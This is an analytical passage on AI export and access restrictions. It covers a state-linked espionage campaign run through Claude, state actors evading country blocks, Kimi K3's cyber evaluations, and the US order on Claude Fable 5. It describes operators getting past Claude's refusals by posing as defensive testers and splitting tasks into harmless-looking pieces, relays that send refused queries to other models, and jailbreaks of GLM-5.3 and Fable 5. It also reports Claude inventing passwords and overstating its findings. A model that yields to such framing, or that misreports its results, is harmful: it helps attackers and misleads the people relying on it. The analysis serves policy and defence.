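| Everyone else | Most of the world, including India, Poland, Switzerland and Singapore | Local companies generally needed a licence; American and allied companies could place weights there on security conditions |
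| Arms-embargoed countries and Macao | China, Russia, Iran and others | The government would normally refuse |

The rule was meant to stop American companies from building their largest data centres, and storing their best models, in places where a foreign state could get at them. It didn't cover access to hosted models, so a programmer in Warsaw or Delhi could have gone on using one as before, provided the weights stayed where the rule allowed.

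An export rule restricts exporters, and thieves are already breaking the law, so the rule could reduce theft only by keeping weights out of places where they are easy to steal. Its country groups were a poor guide to which places those were. Poland, a NATO member, was in the same group as countries with close ties to Beijing, and only 10 of the European Union's 27 members were in the group of closest allies. Keeping weights on a server in Germany also does not stop a Chinese agency from attacking over the network. The best defence of the rule is probably its security conditions, which would have required a company building data centres in the Gulf to protect its weights there to a government-approved standard. Customers were unlikely to insist on that.

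The threshold had a problem of its own. A common estimate of the operations needed for training is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × tokens

DeepSeek's V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1, uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That implies about 3.3 × 10^24 training operations, roughly a thirtieth of the threshold. Distillation makes training compute an even worse measure of a model's abilities, because it reduces the computing needed to reach them. A threshold that high would have covered only the few models trained with the most computing, which may be all the government wanted, but it would have missed others with some of the same dangerous skills.

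Nvidia and other American technology companies opposed the rule, and the Trump administration agreed with them. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officers not to enforce it. It said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Developers could again keep their weights anywhere outside the embargoed countries. In June 2026, the US government again used export controls on AI models, this time to restrict foreigners' access to two Claude models, regardless of where the weights were kept.

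## The 2025 espionage campaign run through Claude

Spies who want to use a closed model can open accounts with its developer, which is much easier than stealing the weights. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group had done this and used Claude to attack about thirty organisations. Anthropic had never offered Claude in mainland China. It found the group in mid-September, days after it had also barred Chinese-owned companies abroad from using Claude.

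### What Claude did and what people did

The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Human operators picked each target. Software they built divided the attack into small technical jobs and passed these to several copies of Claude. Claude looked for weaknesses, broke into systems, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. Most of the tools were ordinary open-source security programs.

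Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work. The operators got around this by claiming to work for cybersecurity firms doing defensive tests. They also gave Claude separate jobs that each looked legitimate, without showing it the whole plan.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, based on the pace, volume and pattern of the requests. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. Anthropic sees only what passes through Claude, so the true share could be lower if the group did other work elsewhere, such as checking results by hand.

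Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions. Claude also made things up, reporting passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as important discoveries. The operators therefore had to check its claims, which must have used up some of the time they saved.

### How Anthropic ended it

The group got past the country block and carried out its attacks despite Claude's training to refuse harmful requests. Its sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's monitoring, which exposed the campaign. Over the next ten days, Anthropic closed accounts as it identified them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

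Because Claude is a hosted model, Anthropic could link the accounts and identify the victims. No developer could have done that if the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines.

Closing the accounts ended Claude's part in the campaign but may not have stopped the spying. Anthropic found signs that the group had given other teams its access to some victims' networks, and those teams could carry on without Claude. The warnings may therefore have mattered more than the bans. Anthropic didn't explain how the group had opened its accounts, so it is unclear whether the group used a VPN, a reseller or a helper abroad to get past the block.

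### Doubts about Anthropic's account

Outsiders mostly have to rely on Anthropic's account of the campaign. The company named no victims and gave no evidence for blaming the Chinese state. It also published none of the technical traces, such as the attackers' internet addresses, that other security companies could have compared with their own records.

The attribution has also become slightly more tentative. In 2025 Anthropic called the group state-sponsored, and Woodward and Rogoyski describe the attribution as high-confidence. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* referred to "a suspected state-sponsored campaign". This may only be Anthropic's usual wording, since it also uses "suspected" for other groups. But Anthropic also wrote that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an operation, a point repeated in the headline of CyberScoop's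 *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*. If so, the 2025 group's professionalism is weaker evidence of a state sponsor than it seemed at the time.

Other analysts questioned how new the campaign was. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, these analysts stressed that the tools were unsophisticated and that the new part was coordinating them at high volume. Anthropic agrees about the tools, so the disagreement is mostly about how alarming the campaign was. A month before Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI had reported no evidence that its models gave hackers new abilities. Both companies' findings can be true, because a model can do hackers' work much faster without giving them new abilities.

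Some critics also question the companies' motives. Woodward and Rogoyski write that some of the AI industry's announcements about dangerous cyber abilities might count as "Fear, Uncertainty and Doubt", made by companies that need enormous investment. Anthropic, which sells AI, urges security teams in its 2025 report to use AI for defence. The National (2026) quoted an X user who complained that Anthropic's September 2026 claims were also impossible to verify and that the media repeated them uncritically.

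Anthropic says it discloses these cases so that other companies and governments can protect themselves. It argues that it should keep releasing capable models because defenders need the same abilities, and says its own investigators used Claude extensively on this case. It also admits that it can see only how Claude is used. A company inventing a story to sell its product would probably not have mentioned that the model made up passwords or helped break into government agencies, so the core of the account is believable. However, the claim that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work and the link to Beijing rest on evidence that only Anthropic has seen.

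The September 2026 report is easier to check because Anthropic published internet addresses and domain names for many of the cases. Microsoft had also independently described one of the methods, an attack on hotel Wi-Fi, two months earlier.

### Cases from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea

Other threat reports show that the 2025 group was one of many to get past a country restriction. The table counts the cases linked to four blocked countries in three OpenAI reports, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025), *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) and *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026), and in Anthropic's September 2026 report. It leaves out distillation cases, including Anthropic's accusations against seven Chinese laboratories.

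| Linked to | OpenAI, three reports | Anthropic, September 2026 | What the users did |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 7 | 9 | hacking, surveillance of dissidents and Uyghurs, fake social media accounts, military software, a dating scam |
| Russia | 4 | 5 | malware, spying on Ukraine and its supporters, propaganda, drone software |
| Iran | 0 | 5 | propaganda, domestic surveillance, malware, tracking US warships |
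| North Korea | 1, suspected | 0 | malware and phishing |

The counts are rough. One case may be a single account or a group of sixteen, and a few were assigned to a country by the users' language because OpenAI didn't establish where they were. Not everyone was in the country they worked for. One of the Russian propagandists was in the Central African Republic, where Anthropic also doesn't offer access.

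The low figure for North Korea illustrates what such counts miss. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) described a North Korean scheme to get jobs by fraud. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) described similar accounts. OpenAI couldn't determine where the users were, but suspected that some were contractors, including people in the United States. A location test can't stop a contractor in the United States, and the company may never connect that person with North Korea.

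Google also publishes threat reports, including one in 2026 on distillation, according to Anthropic.

### How the developers found them

Many of the users hid their location well enough to get an account, then revealed it in conversation. Three groups of Iranian propagandists reached Claude through VPNs and foreign phone numbers but told it where they were and which state institutions they worked for. Some of their documents carried an institution's branding.

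OpenAI had to infer more in the case of a supposed Hong Kong consulting firm that was drafting approaches to US officials. The accounts' users wrote in the simplified characters used on the mainland and were active mostly during mainland business hours, according to OpenAI. In another case, someone registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that other companies had linked to phishing.

Outsiders supplied some of the leads. Meta pointed OpenAI to a Russian operation in Africa, and the research project All Eyes on Wagner tipped off Anthropic about the propagandist in the Central African Republic. OpenAI also gave Anthropic a lead on a network in Kenya, a country both companies serve.

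Checking an account when it opens can't find misuse that hasn't started. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a small Russian team that built software for a swarm of attack drones. The team created the accounts between late 2025 and early 2026 and started the drone project in mid-May. It used eight of the nine only for ordinary freelance programming. A strict location test would have kept out all nine, but the team routed its traffic through rented servers.

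The country rule did help Anthropic in two cases where the content of the requests was ambiguous. Researchers in unsupported countries were using Claude to study and redesign toxins, which could lead to painkillers or to weapons. Anthropic's biology filter let most of this work through by design, because the filter is intended to stop novices from making known weapons. Anthropic closed the accounts in May 2026 for breaking its regional rules, without having to prove that anyone meant harm.

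The same rule also affects people who are not suspected of wrongdoing. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. Few other published findings show what people who evade a block are doing, although this one covers only institutions that Anthropic already considered a concern.

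### What happened after the bans

Some of the banned users came back. In May 2026 Anthropic's biology filter blocked a grant application for research that could have made a virus more dangerous. Anthropic investigated and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists in blocked countries access to Claude. It closed the accounts and worked with partners to take down the relays, but the operator regained access within days.

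The platform also shows how monitoring can fail on a hosted model. It sent its traffic through a service where nobody kept the content of the requests, which honest companies use to protect confidential data. Its developers also wrote software to send biology questions to other companies' more permissive models when Claude would refuse them. Anthropic's filter still worked on the requests that reached it, but the scientists could get their answers from the other models.

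OpenAI reported a similar case. In October 2025 a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the user asked it to polish a progress report on what OpenAI said was clearly the same campaign. The user's other reports mentioned Chinese models, including DeepSeek and Qwen, running on the operators' own computers, but OpenAI couldn't show that the operators had used these models to plan this campaign.

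The refusal to write the posts didn't prevent the campaign, but the campaign achieved little. Its YouTube videos had single-digit views, and the user said social media companies removed nearly 200 of its accounts in the first few days. The companies that hosted the posts probably did more to limit the harm than the refusal did.

People can use another model alongside an American one. A Chinese military researcher who used Claude to build software for suppressing air defences also connected that software to a model on an internal network, so he still had that model if Anthropic's ban cut off his access to Claude.

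### Why the reports can't measure a block

Threat reports count people who got past a block and whom the developer then caught. In symbols,

reported cases = N × e × d

where N is the number of people in a country who want to misuse the model, e is the share who evade the block and d is the share of evaders the developer detects. The effect of the block depends on the people missing from this formula, those who gave up and those who switched to another model.

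Two invented countries show how much this matters.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Would-be misusers | 1,000 | 500 |
| Give up | 500 | 50 |
| Switch to another model | 300 | 250 |
| Evade the block | 200 | 200 |
| Evaders the developer catches | 50 | 50 |

Suppose the developer would have caught 40% of the misusers without a block, and that the substitute model is 60% as useful as the blocked one in A and 90% as useful in B. The block then cuts undetected misuse in A from the equivalent of 600 people to 330, but raises it in B from 300 to 375. The developer would report 50 cases from each country, so its threat report would not show this difference.

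Changes in the number of reported cases over time are also hard to interpret. More cases from China may mean more misuse, better detection or a decision to publish more. No cases would appear if a block worked perfectly, but also if every evader went undetected.

The published cases aren't a fair sample of the detected ones either. Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel. It describes only a few hacking operations in detail, but it banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. OpenAI calls its findings on Chinese government users "a limited snapshot". Careless users are also easier to catch, so the reports are likely to include more about Iranian propagandists who name their employer than about a hacking team that never does.

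It is also unclear from the reports why people bother to evade a block. The two Chinese influence operations in OpenAI's June 2026 report used VPNs to reach ChatGPT, although Chinese models can write social media comments well. OpenAI said it could not determine why. If the operators just preferred ChatGPT, a stricter block would probably have moved them to a Chinese model without hindering them much.

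Better evidence would have to come from a country gaining or losing access. The developer could publish its rate of detected misuse there before and after the change, alongside the rates in similar countries where access stayed the same. Those figures would still miss people who switched to another company's model, unless that company published its figures too, and nobody could count those who switched to an open-weight model on their own computers.

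## Kimi K3, a capable model outside the access rules

Anyone whom Anthropic or OpenAI turns away can download Kimi K3 instead. Moonshot AI, one of the Chinese companies that Anthropic accused of distilling Claude, announced the model on 16 July 2026. Its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), said the weights would follow by 27 July. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reported that they came out on time, but with a restrictive licence. The licence only stops people who respect it, and users in Tehran or Moscow can download the files without a location check, so K3 is a good test of displacement.

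Not everyone who has K3's files can run them. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators (specialised AI chips). The files take up about 1.56 terabytes, and vLLM, a common program for running such models, needs at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. If one chip rents for $5 an hour (an assumed price), eight cost $40 an hour. A criminal gang can afford that, but a hobbyist would more likely use K3 through Moonshot's app or another company's servers, where the host can record requests and close accounts. Switching to an open-weight model therefore doesn't always let people avoid monitoring, but it does let them choose a host that doesn't monitor requests.

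Demand was high enough that Moonshot ran out of computing capacity and stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after the launch, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*.

### What the British and American institutes tested

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), two government bodies that test advanced models, examined K3's hacking ability before the weights came out. They published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* on 23 July 2026.

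One test was ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model is given each flaw and has to turn it into an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to attack. It earns partial credit for each stage, from crashing V8 to arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the victim's machine. K3 scored 32%, against 24% for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open-weight model for hacking. But K3 never reached the final stage, whereas the best closed models reached it on 20 of the 41 tasks on average. K3 may still be able to reach it, because no successes in 41 attempts is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 7% if the tasks were equally hard.

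The other test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The institutes gave each model a foothold in the network and up to 100 million tokens per attempt. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the leading American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, and the two strongest closed models did so six and seven times. With so few attempts, K3's one success is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

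K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

The institutes called their results preliminary. K3's overall cyber score came from ExploitBench alone, so it is less certain than the other models' scores. The simulated network had no defenders, did not penalise actions that would set off alarms, and was deliberately built with a route through it. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once someone had given it access.

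They also switched off the American models' filters to measure the most those models could do. This matters for displacement because a customer who asks Claude for a working Chrome exploit will normally run into the filters. A misuser who can't jailbreak the closed models gets only part of the advantage measured by the gap between 0 and 20. In the small model from the beginning, r was how useful the substitute is compared with the blocked model. For someone who wants exploits and can't get past the filters, r could be above 1 even though K3 is the weaker model.

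*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, reports similar results. K3 was much more reliable than earlier open-weight models over long attacks, because it kept track of its progress and recovered from failed attempts. But its research into software flaws, like GLM-5.2's before it, did not produce an attack with a proven effect.

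In August Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which overtook K3 as the best open-weight model at hacking. Anthropic compared it with Claude Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic had held back from general release in April because of its hacking skills. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced 50 full exploits in 410 attempts on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview produced 56, a difference that could easily be chance. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests and failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but CAISI also found GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber work.

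### The claim that K3 learned from Claude Fable 5

In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI wrote that Moonshot had extracted "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train K3. If K3 got its abilities from Claude, a country restriction that kept Moonshot away from Claude could have made K3 a worse substitute.

Moonshot had little time for this. It had about 18 days with Fable 5 before it announced K3, because the model was public for only three days in June, before a US order led Anthropic to withdraw it, and then again from 1 July.

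Eighteen days was probably long enough to collect the data. At the rate Anthropic reported for Alibaba's campaign, about 640,000 exchanges a day, it would yield about 11.5 million exchanges. If exchanges are as long as Lambert assumes, that is 115 to 290 billion tokens, several times the size of Olmo 3's whole fine-tuning set. A company that already had accounts could also have moved quickly, as MiniMax did after an earlier Claude release.

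Using the data in time would have been harder. The first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, takes months for a model of K3's size, so Moonshot must have nearly finished it by June. It could only have used Fable 5's answers at the end of training, for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which are among the purposes the agencies list for Moonshot's copying. But their section on the company gives no dates or volumes for Fable 5, and its list of copied models includes "GPT-3", a 2020 model that K3 could have learned little from.

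Moonshot's launch post gives Fable 5's results on several tests. An unnamed third party ran one of them. In another, a long coding test, Fable 5 "hit fallbacks" on 35% of the tasks, which seems to mean that a different model took over. So Moonshot or somebody working with it ran Fable 5 on hard programming tasks in those few weeks, although Anthropic bars Chinese companies. This proves that they had access to Fable 5, but not that Moonshot trained on its output. The testing may also account for some of the suspicious traffic, because a benchmark sends the same difficult tasks repeatedly. But records of Fable 5 solving such tasks would make excellent training data, and Moonshot could have used them for both testing and training.

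The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, thinks distillation from Claude, probably mostly from Fable 5, clearly contributed to K3's gains but was "nothing close to the whole story". He points out that K3's unofficial score on Epoch AI's index is exactly on the trend line for Chinese models, and that its great size explains many of the gains. A large late boost from Fable 5 should have put K3 above the line. The argument isn't conclusive, because the agencies also accuse the makers of earlier Chinese models of copying, so the trend line may already include some distillation.

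Copying may also help explain why K3 is weak at hacking, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested. A distiller can learn only from the answers the stronger model gives, and filters block many answers about exploits. According to Moonshot's post, 10% of the tasks in one of its own coding tests triggered the "cyber guard" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If this explanation is right, the filters on closed models limit what copies learn as well as what customers can do, whichever country the copier is in.

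Moonshot probably used some Claude output late in K3's training, perhaps including some from Fable 5. But a few weeks of Fable 5 data is unlikely to account for most of what K3 can do.

### How far behind open-weight models are

The value of a country restriction depends on how long the blocked model stays ahead of the models that anyone can download. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this with the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models:

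lag = the date an open model's weights came out − the first date a public closed model scored as high

K3's lag was 95 days. Its successor, K3.1 Pro, was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared since. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

The lag grows daily until a better open-weight model is released, then drops, so estimates made at different times will differ. As of May, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Raschka also notes that developers may have reached these scores earlier with private models, which would make the lag behind the best existing models longer.

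In hacking the gap seems to be wider. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, 16 October 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. In July, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had estimated a gap of four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, down from six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. The two studies used different tests, so they don't show that the gap widened again between July and October. The choice of test can change the estimate considerably. On ExploitBench, a single benchmark about browser flaws, GLM-5.3 roughly matched Mythos Preview only about four months after Anthropic announced it.

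People without access to a large cluster are further behind. According to Tom's Hardware, Mozilla, which makes Firefox and advocates open models, found that the best open-weight model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the leader on a general index, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below.

### Moonshot takes out the hacking material

With K3.1 Pro, Moonshot tried to limit misuse in a way that would still work after it released the weights, by teaching the model less about hacking. It found that hacking material had ended up in the text it used partway through training and in the practice tasks for reinforcement learning. It removed that material from both and kept general programming, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

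On Moonshot's own benchmark of finding and exploiting flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, and a similar version trained without the removal scored 90.5%, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. K3.1 Pro failed twice as often as that version but still did better than its predecessor. Much of hacking is ordinary programming used to exploit other people's mistakes, so a model that programs very well can probably work out many techniques it was not taught. Somebody with enough computing power could also train the missing material back in, although this should take more work than removing refusals.

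Moonshot said it aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is a modest promise because closed models, which have filters and monitoring, set that frontier. An open-weight model can be months behind them and still be the most useful hacking tool that a criminal can run unobserved.

### Attacks with open models and resold access

In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a significant rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents. The attackers combined software for penetration testing, in which organisations have experts break into their systems to find weaknesses, with cheap open models or illegal resellers of model access, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*. The tools look for systems exposed to the internet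 and quickly try lists of weak passwords, according to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*. Some attackers broke into systems or put services out of action. They exploited no new weaknesses, but the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent. The rise coincided with the appearance this year of free tools for automated penetration testing.

In an earlier case in August, researchers at the security company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

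The NCSC found that attackers use both of the main alternatives to an official account, switching to an open model and buying resold access, but this doesn't show that a country restriction was the reason. Neither account of the notice includes how many attackers chose each route, where they were, or whether any developer had ever refused them. An attacker in Manchester, where all three developers offer their models, might choose an open model because nobody monitors it.

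Price could also explain the choice. In UK AISI's tests, one 100-million-token attempt at the simulated network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but someone trying weak passwords on thousands of systems may not need the best model.

This is also why the British attacks are a poor test of how much the gap between K3 and the best closed models matters. The NCSC expects AI to scale up existing tactics more than to find new flaws, according to the Associated Press's summary of its annual report in Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*. Restricting the most advanced models would have done little to stop people guessing passwords, since almost any recent model can help with that.

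### Out of sight, or delayed

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative moves risk elsewhere and may not reduce it. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, writes mainly about proposals to restrict open-weight models, but much of his reasoning also applies to country restrictions. He expects that some people who lose access will use AI informally without oversight, some will depend more on foreign cloud companies, and some will move to providers outside Western regulation. This moves activity that could have been audited to places where hardly anyone can audit it.

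His evidence is mostly indirect. He cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia chips past US export controls, and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using forbidden AI tools. These cases show people evading rules about chips and office software, but not how many would-be misusers move to another model or what they do with it. He also points out that safeguards are fragile on closed models, since researchers removed the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through its official customisation service with ten examples, for less than 20 cents.

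Gomes would prefer to keep people in monitored cloud services with subsidised access, or to let model weights circulate but build checks into chips that report how people use them. He concedes that some people would still leave a monitored service to avoid oversight. Those are the people a developer most wants to stop, so the service might do little about them directly. It could help indirectly, because if students and programmers in blocked countries had legitimate access, fewer honest people would use resellers, and the accounts that still did would deserve more suspicion. Checks in chips would take years to matter, because anyone can run K3 on chips without them.

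The usual reply to Gomes is that even an imperfect restriction gives defenders time. UK AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can act before others get the same abilities without safeguards. Anthropic, for example, gave Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before models like GLM-5.3 arrived, according to Fasano and colleagues.

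How much the time is worth depends on how fast people repair things. If defenders fix a share q of the remaining flaws each month, then after L months

flaws left = flaws found × (1 − q)^L

If defenders fixed 20% of the remaining flaws each month, an invented figure, about 2,600 of 10,000 flaws would be left after six months and about 4,100 after four. Cutting the lead from six months to four would therefore leave attackers with over 50% more flaws.

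A published security fix can also help attackers. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to Firefox users. The model worked backwards from the fixes and built working attacks on six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. A victim only had to load a web page. Defenders with a head start therefore also have to get fixes to users quickly, before attackers can use them to find and exploit the flaws.

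The delay argument supports keeping the weights of dangerous models secret and limiting early access to people the developer trusts, but it gives less support to country restrictions. Anthropic chose Mythos Preview's first users based on trust, and the lag behind closed models would exist even if everyone in the world could buy a Claude subscription. A country restriction adds to the delay only if it slows down copying or keeps out misusers who have no easy way around it. It also denies the head start to defenders in the blocked countries, who use many of the same browsers and servers as defenders elsewhere.

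Those defenders can also use open-weight models. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend them as a hedge for countries that might lose access to American models. Hugging Face, an American company, relied partly on open-weight models to defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July, according to The Decoder.

### Limits on chips and on Chinese exports

Governments can also try to slow the development of open-weight models. Since 19 November 2026 the United States has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Chinese laboratories had been using Nvidia chips in other countries. The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to chips abroad.

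Doubling the interval between Moonshot's releases from six months to twelve would add roughly three months to its average lag on Raschka's measure. The lag grows by a day every day between releases, so its average is the lag at release plus half the time until the next one. The best open-weight model available might slip by less, because other developers would release theirs in between. American companies could also limit the slippage, since the rule doesn't stop them from training open-weight models, and Amazon's Ergo was already within about three months of K3.1 Pro. The rule doesn't affect K3 files that people have already downloaded.

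China's draft export controls from October 2026 would ban the export of AI technology that generates and mutates malware, and would restrict AI tools for discovering vulnerabilities, according to The Indian Express. The draft cites the danger to critical infrastructure and core government systems. Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro about a week later, but the company must have started removing the hacking material well before then, because the removal affected the model's training.

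The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports, AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. K3 and GLM-5.3 would therefore stay available, but their successors might not. GLM-5.3 is very good at finding vulnerabilities, and if officials in Beijing decided that a general model with that skill counts as a restricted tool, Z.ai might need a licence to publish the weights of a successor.

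## The US order that cut foreign access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no quick way to tell Americans from foreigners, so it switched both models off for everyone. The controls lasted eighteen days.

### From launch to shutdown and back

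Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5, which has fewer, went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that invited developers to show advanced models to the government up to 30 days before release, but ruled out compulsory licensing. Anthropic gave the government a preview, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026).

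Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, but also competes with it. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026). An official told reporters that the government had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026).

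Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. From then on the company needed a licence to send Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any country, or to any "foreign person" wherever located, according to the text that News Times (2026) republished from Bloomberg. The requirement also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. HSF Kramer says the company had 90 minutes to comply.

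Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick exempted a list of "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. On 30 June he withdrew the requirement for both, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. Lutnick based the withdrawal on Anthropic's promises to look for security risks, report malicious use and work with the government on future releases, according to Baran's *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). He kept the right to bring the controls back.

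### What the jailbreak did

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave the fullest public version of the government's case. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Sacks said that the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model.

Anthropic described a much smaller problem in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the method essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and that this had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company then gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7,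 and all of them completed it.

Anthropic ran that comparison itself and stood to benefit from the result. But *The Anthropic episode* (Christakis, 2026) says the New York Times reported that some of the officials involved also came to see the document behind the alarm as misleading, because GPT-5.5 could do the same things. Their view counts for more than Anthropic's, since they had no interest in admitting the document was misleading.

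Even so, the comparison covers only what the Amazon researchers got out of Fable 5. An official could accept that none of it was dangerous and still worry about what the next person would get, because the same safeguards block access to Mythos-level hacking skills. Anthropic replies that it deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, and that a minor jailbreak unlocks only those requests and not the harmful ones. By 30 June nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, though Anthropic said that making any model fully resistant to jailbreaks is probably impossible.

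Anthropic has since proposed four criteria for judging how serious a jailbreak is, and they help to explain the disagreement. The first two are how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools and how many kinds of attack it works for. On Anthropic's account, the Amazon method scores low on both. The other two are how easily the jailbreak can be turned into an attack and how easily someone could discover it. A method that amounts to asking for a bug fix would probably score high on these, at least for the flaws it can find.

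The government had other reasons, which don't fit together well. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The official quoted by Axios said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own security, perhaps within weeks. If Fable 5 was simply unsafe, a rule about foreigners wouldn't stop Americans from misusing it. Requiring a licence for Canadians also did little to keep the models from Chinese and Russian spies. Only the need for time to secure government systems explains a short shutdown for everybody, which is what happened, although the letter didn't order it.

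Some people suspected that the order came from a grudge against Anthropic. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk after it sought limits on how the military could use its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order. Senator Warner asked whether "objective national security concerns" were really behind it, CyberScoop reported. The government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on rival models with comparable cyber skills, but two weeks later it asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, so it was worried about more than Anthropic's models. The feud may have affected how quickly officials chose the harshest measure, but no public evidence shows whether it did.

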